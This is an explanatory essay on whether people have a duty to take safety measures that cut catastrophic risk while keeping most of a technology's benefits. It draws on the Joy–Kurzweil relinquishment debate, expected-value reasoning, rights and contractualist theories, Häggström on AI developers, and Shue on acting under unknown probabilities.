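# Safety measures that keep most of a powerful technology's benefits, and whether taking them is a duty

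## The question and the argument in outline

A benefit-preserving measure is a safety measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe from a technology while keeping most of its expected benefits. For example, a laboratory might publish its findings about a dangerous virus but withhold the full genetic sequence, or an engineer might design a machine that cannot copy itself outside the factory. Many writers on ethics and technology hold that taking such measures is a duty, so anyone who builds or uses a dangerous technology without them wrongs the people they put at risk. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have studied whether this duty exists and how far it extends, using cases from biotechnology, nanotechnology, industrial chemistry and artificial intelligence.

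People can use a powerful technology freely, give it up, or use it with precautions. In a dispute that began in 2000, one side favored giving such technologies up and the other favored using them with precautions.

### How much to give up

Bill Joy (2000) made the case for giving up dangerous technologies in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He expected genetic engineering to treat most diseases, and he took seriously the hope that nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, would bring cheap solar power and longer lives. But he feared both technologies, and robotics, because an engineered germ or a microscopic robot could copy itself and spread, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought that small groups and even individuals could create the new dangers,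 because doing so would take little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants.

Joy considered one kind of precaution, the defensive shield. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a sort of immune system for the living world, made of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a system might attack the living world itself, and that developing shields against engineered organisms or robots would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He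 admitted that the model fits badly in one respect, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that autumn in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and that some relinquishment was right, but disagreed about how much. He accepted giving up particular dangerous things within a field. He rejected giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, or all technology, as the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski had demanded. Giving up a whole field, he argued, would mean telling millions of people with cancer that research on their treatments had stopped because someone might one day misuse it. He also thought a broad ban would fail to prevent misuse, since it would drive the work underground and leave the expertise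 to terrorists and other people who ignore rules.

He called the remaining level "fine-grained" relinquishment and said that the ethics of responsible technologists should include it. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that asks nanotechnologists to forgo any physical device that can replicate itself in a natural environment. His second example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle named the "Broadcast Architecture", each device must get those instructions from a secure central server, so the operators can stop replication by withholding them.

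This reply is in tension with Kaczynski's view, which Kurzweil quotes with approval, that the good and bad parts of modern technology depend on one another and that nobody can keep only the good. If that were always true, fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible. The two claims are compatible only where the benefits don't depend on the dangerous feature. A factory machine can build solar panels without being able to survive in a forest, so its owner loses little by following the Foresight guideline. A vaccine researcher who studies how a virus spreads is in a harder position, because the same knowledge may be both useful and dangerous.

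Other critics also attacked relinquishment. Max More, a futurist philosopher, pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called worldwide relinquishment a utopian fantasy that would become a dystopia if anyone tried to enforce it. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued in MIT Technology Review that nobody can tell in advance which technologies to forgo. Engineers designed radar for war, but it became a foundation of air travel, and people still disagree about whether cars have been good for society on balance. This objection also applies to Kurzweil, who has to choose what to restrict, but it is weaker against him because a mistaken narrow restriction sacrifices much less of the benefit than a mistaken ban on a field.

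Five years later the two men agreed about an actual case. American scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the government had put its full genome in a public database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called this "extremely foolish". Under their proposal, scientists could still study the virus and publish particular insights, such as the role of one mutation that helped make it so deadly, but would share the exact sequence only with researchers who could give suitable security assurances. Joy could accept this because it limited knowledge, and Kurzweil could because it let medical research continue.

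### When a measure is worth taking

Comparing such a proposal with a ban, or with doing nothing, requires a way to weigh the danger against the benefits. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths, up to human extinction, but definitions differ on where "very many" begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) reports in his review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The definition that Congress added to *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the United States Code in 2022 has no numerical threshold. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers AI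 models among the most capable of their time, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Counting deaths alone, California's threshold is about 200,000 times lower than Bostrom and Ćirković's, so an argument that works for "catastrophic risk" in one sense may not work for the other.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Even a tiny probability can matter a good deal. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. (Edward Teller, who had raised the worry, later dismissed it entirely.) About 2.3 billion people were then alive, so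 a three-in-a-million chance meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 units of benefit and carries a 2% risk of a disaster that would destroy 10,000 units. A safety measure would halve the risk to 1% and keep 95 of the 100 units. Its retained share, the fraction of the expected benefits that remains after people adopt it, is 95%. Assume it costs nothing to run. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 100 units (1% of 10,000), and adopting the measure loses 5 units of benefit, so it is clearly worth taking.

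The general rule is an inequality. A measure is worth taking, compared with free use, when

(old risk − new risk) × loss > benefits given up + direct cost.

Dividing the right-hand side by the loss gives the break-even reduction, the smallest fall in risk that offsets the benefits given up. Here it is 5 divided by 10,000, or 0.05 percentage points, which would lower the risk from 2% to 1.95%. The estimated reduction of a full percentage point could therefore be twenty times too high and the measure would still break even. This is useful when nobody knows the true reduction, because one only has to judge whether it plausibly exceeds the break-even figure.

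Many real measures fail this test. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart that American spending on homeland security would have to stop 1,667 attacks on the scale of the failed Times Square bombing of 2010 each year, or more than four a day, to justify its cost. The costs on the right-hand side of the inequality are also easy to undercount. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart list costs that appear in no security budget, including the extra fuel that airlines burn to carry heavier cockpit doors and some 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 that they attribute to fear of flying and the nuisance of passenger screening.

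The inequality compares the measure with free use only. Joy's option belongs in the comparison too, and it changes the result:

| Option | Expected benefits | Risk | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 100 | 2% | 200 | −100 |
| Use with the measure | 95 | 1% | 100 | −5 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The measure is much better than free use, but giving the technology up is slightly better still. Use with precautions would be better than giving it up only if the remaining risk fell below 0.95%, the level at which the expected loss equals the 95 units of benefit. A measure that cut the risk to 0.5% would have a net value of 45 units.

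The last row, however, assumes that giving up the technology removes all the danger. If Kurzweil is right that bans push research underground, a ban loses the benefits and keeps part of the danger. In this example, a ban that left even a 0.05% chance of the same disaster would be worth −5, no better than the measure. Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Joy is therefore about whether a ban can achieve the zero in that row.

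### From "worth taking" to "required"

The argument that such measures are a duty has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The possible loss is catastrophic.
2. The measure lowers its likelihood.
3. Most of the technology's expected benefits remain.
4. People must take precautions that lower a catastrophic risk and leave most of the benefits in place.
5. So people who use the technology must take the measure.

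The first three premises are claims of fact, and the inequality roughly shows why each is included. If the loss in the example were 100 units instead of 10,000, halving the risk would gain only 1 unit, and the measure would not satisfy the inequality. If the measure did not lower the risk, it would gain nothing to offset the 5 units.

The reason for the third premise is less obvious, because a measure can satisfy the inequality without it. A measure that kept only 40 of the 100 units would still pass, since it would gain 100 and give up 60. Bostrom (2012) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that on many theories of value even a fairly small cut in the risk to humanity's whole future has enormous expected value. If the loss is that large, the break-even reduction shrinks almost to nothing, and even drastic sacrifices pass easily. The third premise limits the argument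 to modest demands. It is easier to believe that people must give up a twentieth of a benefit to protect others than that they must give up most of it.

The remaining premise, the fourth, is the only one that contains a "must", and calculation alone cannot establish it. A homeowner whose new boiler would pay for itself in three years has a good reason to buy one, but wrongs nobody by keeping the old one. Calling a measure required means that leaving it out is wrong, and usually that it wrongs someone in particular.

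The inequality also adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. A company might collect all 100 units while the risk falls on neighbours who get nothing. Those neighbours seem to have a complaint that the total leaves out, even if the company's profit is large enough to outweigh the risk. In another case, the 5 lost units might all fall on patients waiting for a drug, who could fairly ask why they should bear the whole loss for everybody's safety.

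A duty must also fall on someone. Joy said that if he came to believe his own work on reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work". But if nine laboratories publish a genome sequence, a tenth prevents very little by withholding it. The 1918 flu genome was already public when Kurzweil and Joy objected to its release, and they compared withdrawing it to getting horses back into a barn. A measure can be well worth taking if all laboratories take it but nearly useless if only one does, and it is not obvious what duty a single laboratory then has.

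Conversely, a precaution might be a duty even if nobody can do the calculation. The philosopher Henry Shue has set out conditions for acting on a danger whose probability is unknown. The argument's conclusion also applies only to people who keep using the technology. In the worked example, giving up the technology was the better choice, so a user who took the measure would have met the requirement in line 5 but might still be doing something wrong.

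Someone judging a real proposal does best to start with the fourth premise, because it sets the standard of proof for the other three. That means asking what people owe to those they put at risk, what they owe when the odds are unknown, and where courts and regulators have drawn the line. The next step is to look for measures that satisfy the third premise, including differential technology development, which speeds up protective technologies and holds back dangerous ones. AI models are a useful test case because we can examine how much use is lost. After that, it is worth estimating the loss, the reduction in risk, and the benefits people lose when a measure delays a technology. The last step is to recheck the second premise, because people may behave less carefully once a safety measure is in place, which may offset some of the estimated reduction in risk.

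## Why a cheap precaution may be owed to the people at risk

Four moral principles could each make it a duty to take an effective precaution that requires little sacrifice. These principles say that people must choose whatever has the best expected outcome, rescue others when they can do so at little sacrifice to themselves, avoid exposing others to danger without sufficient reason, and follow rules that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Someone who rejects one of these principles may still accept another, so the duty doesn't depend on a single moral theory.

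### Choosing the best expected outcome

Consequentialists judge an act by its results alone. They argue that using a dangerous technology without a cheap, effective precaution is wrong, because using it with the precaution has a higher expected value, and an act is wrong if the agent could have chosen another with a higher expected value. In the earlier worked example, giving up the technology had a higher expected value than either free or careful use, so by that standard both were wrong.

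The expected results of skipping a precaution matter, as well as the actual ones. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) describes an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before one very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She leaves it as it is, and it holds. If only actual results counted, her decision would have been right, but few people believe it was.

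Hansson grants that maximizing expected value makes sense for frequent events. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance doesn't even out over a single nuclear war, so the best argument for maximizing expected value is weakest for catastrophes. This leaves the case for cheap precautions largely intact, because most people who distrust expected value for rare disasters want more caution than it recommends. The exception is people who would ignore very small probabilities altogether.

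The more serious objection is that the sum ignores who gains and who loses. In another of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so expected value favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If only the sum justifies a precaution, a large enough benefit to strangers likewise cancels the duty to take it, and the people left in danger have no special claim to the precaution.

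### Rescue at little cost

In his essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer described someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy the walker's clothes, and hardly anyone thinks that excuses walking on. Applied to precautions, his principle gives this argument:

1. People who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
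2. A catastrophe would be very bad, and the measure makes it less likely.
3. The small share of benefits lost to the measure is not of comparable importance.
4. So people ought to take the measure.

This principle requires less than consequentialism does, because people must only prevent bad outcomes, not bring about the best one. But the drowning child will certainly die without help, whereas a safety measure only reduces the chance of harm. The natural fix is to make the duty depend on the chance of success. A bystander would still have to throw a rope that had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the child.

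The walker can also see the child, while nobody knows who would die in a future pandemic. Hansson gives an example that shows why this may matter little. Three chemicals each give cancer to five people out of 1,000. The first causes a liver cancer that almost never occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which patients would have stayed healthy. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on saving people they cannot name, but the suffering is the same, and Hansson finds the difference in spending hard to defend, though he allows that people may have special duties to those they can identify.

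The pond also differs from most technology cases in that the walker didn't push the child in, whereas a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus without proper air filters creates the danger itself. Many people hold that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. Someone who denied any duty to wade into the pond could still insist that the laboratory fit the filters. Singer's principle is more useful for those who could reduce a danger they had no part in creating, such as a software company that could give its screening program to other firms' laboratories.

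### A right against exposure

Theories of rights start from the idea that imposing a risk needs a special justification. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless something overrides that right. He then tries out a series of rules to find the condition that would override it.

Hansson's final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only within a social system that shares out risks equitably and leaves her better off. If any greater benefit were enough, a polluting factory could endanger its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained more than they lost. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would stop car traffic, because she gains nothing from a stranger's drive. Hansson's rule allows people to exchange risks. Drivers can accept risks from one another because each of them gets to drive, and a woman may live beside a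 factory whose product she never uses while someone far away lives beside the factory that supplies her. The system must also be equitable, because otherwise one class could be made to do all the dangerous work as long as it was slightly better off than it would be outside society.

The argument for a precaution then runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to risk, unless the risk is part of a fair system that benefits them.
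2. When a cheap measure would remove part of a risk, the people in danger gain almost nothing from bearing that part.
3. So leaving the measure out violates their right.

On this view, the user of a technology has to explain to each person at risk why she should face the danger, and can't do so by pointing to other people's profits.

Hansson points out that if everyone put at risk had to give actual consent, each of us could veto our neighbours' cars and coal stoves, and we would all block one another. He doesn't think hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to in a fair starting position, settles the matter either, because cautious and bold people would agree to different rules.

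The philosopher Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, bases a more detailed theory on two principles. One gives each person a right against exposure, so others need sufficient reasons before they may put her at risk of any relevant harm. The other gives each person a right, within limits, to do things that endanger other people. The right against exposure comes first, because the person acting can decide whether to go ahead and the people in danger cannot.

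Steigleder classifies risks by which of the competing rights would suffer more. He generally permits risks of minor harm, such as passing on a cold, and of damage that the agent can fully compensate. He also permits risks of serious harm to individuals if the agent takes the precautions needed to control them. Driving, for example, is permissible only with due attention. He prohibits risks of catastrophe by default, even if they seem controllable. They can be justified by the informed and voluntary consent of those affected, by the more urgent rights of others, or by being an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone from greater risks. It is hard to call a risk unavoidable if the user could remove it with little sacrifice.

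Consent also doesn't always excuse failing to take a precaution. Steigleder considers a worker who accepts exposure to dangerous chemicals because the only alternative is unemployment. The choice may be rational, but it doesn't entitle the employer to expose him, especially where effective protection would be relatively easy to provide. A surgeon who offers a dying patient a risky operation is in a different position because there is no safer option to offer.

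Steigleder argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no harm occurs. He uses the case of Smith, who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, but Smith still acted wrongly, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded. The philosopher Rahul Kumar extends the point to future generations, as Erman and Möller (2018) report in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*. In a case from Derek Parfit, a community chooses an energy policy that makes life somewhat better for a century but might release deadly radiation several centuries later. Kumar argues that the community wrongs those later people even if no radiation escapes.

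### Comparing complaints

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks which rules people could justify to one another. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it would break any set of general rules that no one could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two conditions on reasonable rejection. First, people may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people never add up to a large one. Second, they cannot reasonably reject a rule for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

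In Scanlon's best-known example, which Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a man is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. To rescue him, others would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, annoying millions of viewers. They must do it, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his.

For precautions, the argument is:

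1. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any rule that permits it.
2. People can reasonably reject a rule that burdens them much more than some alternative would burden anyone.
3. A rule that permits use without the measure leaves people in danger of death, while a rule that requires the measure costs each user a small part of the benefit.
4. So use without the measure is wrong.

The third step depends on how strong a complaint a chance of death supports. Endörfer discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be hurt. Some contractualists assess complaints before anyone knows the outcome ("ex ante") and discount each complaint by its probability. On this view, a one-in-a-million chance of injury weighs less than the loss of air travel,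 so flying is permissible. Others look at the expected outcome ("ex post"). Since someone will almost certainly be hurt, they give that person's complaint its full weight, whoever the person turns out to be, and they conclude that flying is wrong.

Both positions have awkward results. Elizabeth Ashford objects that, without discounting, we would have to avoid every remote risk of severe harm to people who don't share the benefits, which would be extremely burdensome. Steuwer discusses a case from Michael Otsuka that counts against discounting. A government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. One would cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg. The other would spread dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a genetic weakness that nobody has yet identified. If each Californian's complaint is discounted to a one-in-40-million chance of death, Bob has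 the strongest complaint, and the government should let a person die to save his leg.

Steuwer avoids this result by discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. The Californian with the genetic weakness already faces certain death from the dust, so that person's complaint keeps its full weight. But if a roulette wheel chose the victim at random, nobody would face more than a one-in-40-million chance of death, and Steuwer accepts that the government could then spare Bob's leg. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live with.

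The dispute matters much less for a large risk of extinction than for air travel. If everybody dies together, each person's chance of dying equals the probability of the disaster, so a measure that halves a 2% risk lowers everyone's chance of death by one percentage point. Even after discounting, a person's complaint about being denied that reduction is far stronger than another person's complaint about losing a twentieth of a benefit.

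If the probability of extinction is one in a million, the discounted complaint is about as weak as the complaint of the people under the flight paths. Endörfer's version of the ex post view would not strengthen it, because that version gives a complaint full weight only when it is nearly certain that someone will be hurt. Contractualists of either kind also refuse to add up eight billion small complaints, so they support a precaution less strongly here than a consequentialist would. They would still require a measure if its burden on each user were even smaller than the small risk it removes.

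Endörfer explains that Kumar defends air travel on the condition that airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so anyone who wants to justify a risk of extinction on Kumar's terms can rely only on due care.

### The same good by a safer route

All four arguments compare using the technology with the safety measure to using it without. Suppose a company defends unprotected use by pointing to the cancers the technology will cure. If patients would get the same cures with the measure in place, the cures cannot justify the extra danger. Only the benefits that the measure removes could justify it. In the worked example, the measure removes 5 of the 100 units of benefit. A consequentialist cancels the other 95 because they appear under both options. In Singer's terms, the company gives up only 5. The people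 at risk gain only their share of those 5 units from the extra danger, and nobody can complain about losing the other 95, because the measure preserves them.

Medical ethics already contains this rule. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, allows experiments on people only for results "unprocurable by other methods". Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argue that the same rule should cover laboratory work that creates new influenza strains likely to spread among people and make them very ill. Such work has no human subjects, so it has mostly been left out of research ethics, and institutions have treated accidental infection as a workplace health issue even though an accident could start a pandemic.

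*The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), a commentary from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, applies the rule and concludes that the experiments fail it. Their supporters expect better vaccines and a better understanding of which wild viruses are dangerous. The commentary argues that both benefits are unlikely because a mutation's effect often depends on the virus's other mutations, so a change that makes a laboratory strain more dangerous may have a different effect in a wild one.

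Kilianski, Nuzzo and Modjarrad (2016), in *Reply to Lipsitch*, reject the claim that safer methods have already delivered the benefits for disease surveillance. They see no scientific consensus about the value or the risks of such research and want experts to assess each pathogen separately. Both sides could accept the Nuremberg rule and still disagree about these experiments, because they disagree about what the safer methods can do. Anyone who invokes the rule therefore has to show that the alternative delivers the same benefits.

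### If every risk counts

Theories of rights face an objection called the problem of paralysis. If people have a right not to be killed, and any action that might kill them violates it, then nobody may drive across town. Setting a minimum probability below which the right no longer applies seems arbitrary. Robert Nozick observed that such a limit does not obviously fit a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

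Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, develops the objection against absolutists, who hold that certain acts, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never convict. If only certain innocence rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. Suppose instead that courts may convict when the chance of innocence is below 5%. A judge may then convict two defendants in unrelated cases, each with a 4% chance of innocence. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84%, which is above the limit, so the two convictions together are impermissible even though each is permissible alone and neither affects the other.

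Applying the limit separately to each potential victim has worse implications. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can instead let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, he must destroy the city, because the brother's risk exceeds the limit and no resident's does. Such a theory would be a poor guide to catastrophes, which can threaten enormous numbers of people with a small chance of death each.

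Huemer's solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If the objection to an act that is certain to violate a right has weight W, the objection to an act with probability p of violating it has weight p × W. A tiny risk is then a weak objection that ordinary benefits can outweigh, while a large risk of killing someone remains a very strong one. Absolutists cannot accept this, but Hansson and Steigleder can accept something close to it, since both allow sufficient reasons to override the right not to be exposed to risk.

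The duty to take cheap precautions is also easier to defend than a general ban on imposing risk, which would forbid even driving. The duty lets people drive as long as their brakes work. The benefits of the activity as a whole must still justify the remaining risk.

### How small duties add up

A well-known drawback of Singer's principle is that it can keep applying. After the walker has saved one child, there may be another in the next pond. Someone who followed the principle without limit would keep giving until a further gift meant sacrificing something comparable to the harm it prevented. Precautions can accumulate in the same way. If each measure keeps 95% of the benefits left by the previous ones, twenty measures together keep only 36%.

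Suppose that each new measure in the worked example halves the remaining risk. The first adds 100 units of safety and removes 5 units of benefit. The fifth adds 6.25 and removes about 4.1. The sixth would add only 3.1 and remove 3.9, so it is not worth taking. A developer who stops after five keeps 77% of the benefits and cuts the risk from 2% to about 0.06%. The case for each measure thus depends on which others are already in place, and people who propose measures one at a time should compare whole packages.

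This reply works less well for rescue, because very many people may need help, and helping some does not make the others' need less urgent. One response is to count what the rescuer has already sacrificed, so that a rescue that requires little sacrifice can become optional after many earlier ones. A duty not to endanger others has a more natural limit, because it grows only with the dangerous things a person chooses to do.

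Some people object that precautions beyond ordinary care are praiseworthy but optional, or what philosophers call supererogatory. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and services her brakes has done her duty. If she also buys an expensive collision warning system, others may admire her, but they would not have blamed her for going without it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that follows the usual standards of its field owes the public nothing more. Consequentialists have trouble accepting that some good acts are optional, since they treat anything less than the best as wrong, but most other people accept it.

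The analogy fails because ordinary care developed for ordinary stakes. A careless driver endangers a few people, and Steigleder's general permission for controlled activities covers only dangers of that kind. For catastrophes, he suggests tolerating measures that do too much rather than too little, unless the measures themselves risk catastrophe. It is also odd to call it a gift when people protect others from a danger they themselves created. The objection is stronger for outsiders who did not create the danger, and for measures that are burdensome or barely reduce it. For cases in between, someone must decide how much care is due, as courts do in negligence cases.

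### AI developers and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this kind of reasoning to companies that build advanced AI. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger from GPT-5, the benefits and possible losses were far greater than in the taxi, and Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people at risk.

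Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the duty of restraint. The difference in stakes strengthens it only if the possible loss has grown by more than the benefit, because a product useful to many millions of people is a much better reason to take a risk than saving five minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and no such catastrophe followed. As with Smith's empty pistol, whether the decision was right depends on what a reasonable person would have assumed beforehand, not on the outcome.

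Häggström concedes that the medical model of informed consent doesn't work for AI development. Informed consent requires that each person have a veto, and if everyone on Earth had one, no large engineering project could go ahead. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. He judged that neither condition was met when he wrote.

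This demand concerns whether companies may build such systems at all, so a developer could take every precaution that keeps most of the benefits and still not satisfy it. But a company that has not asked people's permission also has less excuse for omitting such a precaution. It needs a reason they could accept, and saving a small part of its benefits is a poor reason for leaving them in greater danger.

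Some people would accept a considerable risk of human extinction from AI development. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the name "Faust parameter" for the highest such risk a person would tolerate. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, the overall chance of extinction would be about 51%. This is a practical example of Huemer's difficulty with thresholds.

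Aaronson's reason, the hope of protection from other threats, might justify a 2% risk if there were no safer way to get that protection. But if a precaution offered the same protection at a 1% risk, nothing would justify the other percentage point. Häggström judges the present danger to be well into double-digit percentages, though he acknowledges that others may contest this. Without reliable figures, he argues, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

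## Acting on a danger whose probability is unknown

The inequality in the worked example uses the probability of disaster with and without a measure, but for many feared disasters nobody can supply either figure. Sometimes a rough range is enough. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and would bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. A government should adopt the rule because even the smallest benefit in that range exceeds the cost. But suppose a technology brings $900 million in benefits and could cause many kinds of terrible harm. If there are no known limits on how likely those harms are, a range can't show whether the benefits outweigh them.

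Economists call unknown probability Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette. Henry Shue argues that for some dangers it is wrong to do nothing until someone can calculate the odds.

### Shue's three conditions

Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, argues that people must act promptly against a danger that meets three conditions together:

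1. Massive loss: the possible losses are enormous.
2. Threshold likelihood: the losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can give a figure, because (a) scientists understand the mechanism that would cause them and (b) the conditions for that mechanism to work are building up.
3. Non-excessive costs: preventing the losses does not cost too much.

A danger that meets all three conditions calls for action regardless of its exact probability. Other grounds, such as expected value, may still justify acting on a danger that fails one of them.

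Shue argues that when a disaster's probability is unknown, it may be likely, for all anyone knows. Because the losses would be so terrible, he thinks people should keep pushing the probability towards zero until going further would impose inordinate costs, or until they find compelling evidence that the probability is low. He took the idea of pushing it towards zero from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who discussed how to deal with infinitely or almost infinitely awful prospects when writing about nuclear disarmament in 1985.

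On its own, this argument would justify far too much, since any danger with an unknown probability might be likely, however wild it sounds. Shue calls threshold likelihood the "anti-paranoia requirement" because it rules out such fears. It requires both a theory of how the harm would happen and observations that the conditions for it are building up. Geologists understand how eruptions happen, so a town below a volcano has both if instruments also show magma rising. If the magma has been still for centuries, the conditions are not building up, and Shue's argument does not apply. Nor does it apply to a resident's fear that a new radio mast will set off an eruption, because nobody can explain how it would.

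The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols thinks Shue is wrong to put cost inside the principle. In her view, people should first establish that they have a duty to take precautions, then consider cost when they decide how to carry it out. Shue replies that her principle describes a duty that other considerations may outweigh, whereas he wants conditions that settle what people must do. Those conditions have to include cost, he argues, because otherwise they might require ruinous sacrifices. Suppose a poor island could build a sea wall only by closing its hospitals. Hartzell-Nichols could say that the island has a duty which the cost outweighs, while Shue's argument would not show that it has to build the wall. They would reach the same verdict on a measure that keeps nearly all of a technology's benefits and is cheap to run.

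### Melting ice

Shue's example is climate change. If the Greenland ice sheet melted, the sea would rise by about 7 metres, and the East Antarctic ice sheet holds enough water for another 50. Scientists know that ice sheets melt from warmer air above or warmer water below, and that this has happened before. But several combinations of conditions could start the process, and nobody can say when it might begin or how probable it is, even for a given level of emissions.

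Shue responds that people can prevent a disaster without knowing every combination of conditions that would cause it, provided they can block one condition that all the combinations share. The build-up of carbon dioxide in the air appears to be the shared condition for the melting of the ice sheets, the thawing of the Siberian permafrost and the disruption of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. Observation, theory, computer models and the geological record all support this. Cutting emissions would therefore help prevent several disasters at once, and it would remain worthwhile even if one of them turned out to have another cause.

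Shue also argues that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could melt the ice of West Antarctica. In 2007 the UN's climate panel did not consider a collapse likely in the 21st century. Shue read studies published in 2014 as showing that the collapse had become irreversible, though it would probably take 200 to 300 years. If he was right, people who had waited for a reliable probability before acting would have been too late to prevent the collapse.

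People living now might object that they are paying for their parents' neglect. Shue agrees that this is unfair but, following the philosopher Anja Karnein, thinks the unfairness does not change what they owe later generations. Someone who owes $10 today still owes the full amount even if a swindler cheated them of $5 yesterday. The duty extends only as far as a person can reasonably bear, and Shue thinks the cost of cutting emissions is well within that limit. He cites a 2015 report in which the bank Citigroup found that the extra costs were limited and expected them to lead to savings eventually.

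Sunstein is less sure, because he thinks eliminating the worst climate outcomes would make energy far more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty. He and Shue disagree partly about how far to go, since Shue would stop cutting emissions once further cuts became too costly. But the argument also depends heavily on what counts as "excessive".

### When precaution forbids everything

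Shue's conditions are a narrow version of the precautionary principle, a name for many different rules about uncertain dangers. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone could disagree with that, since it is unreasonable to wait for full certainty before taking a cost-effective measure.

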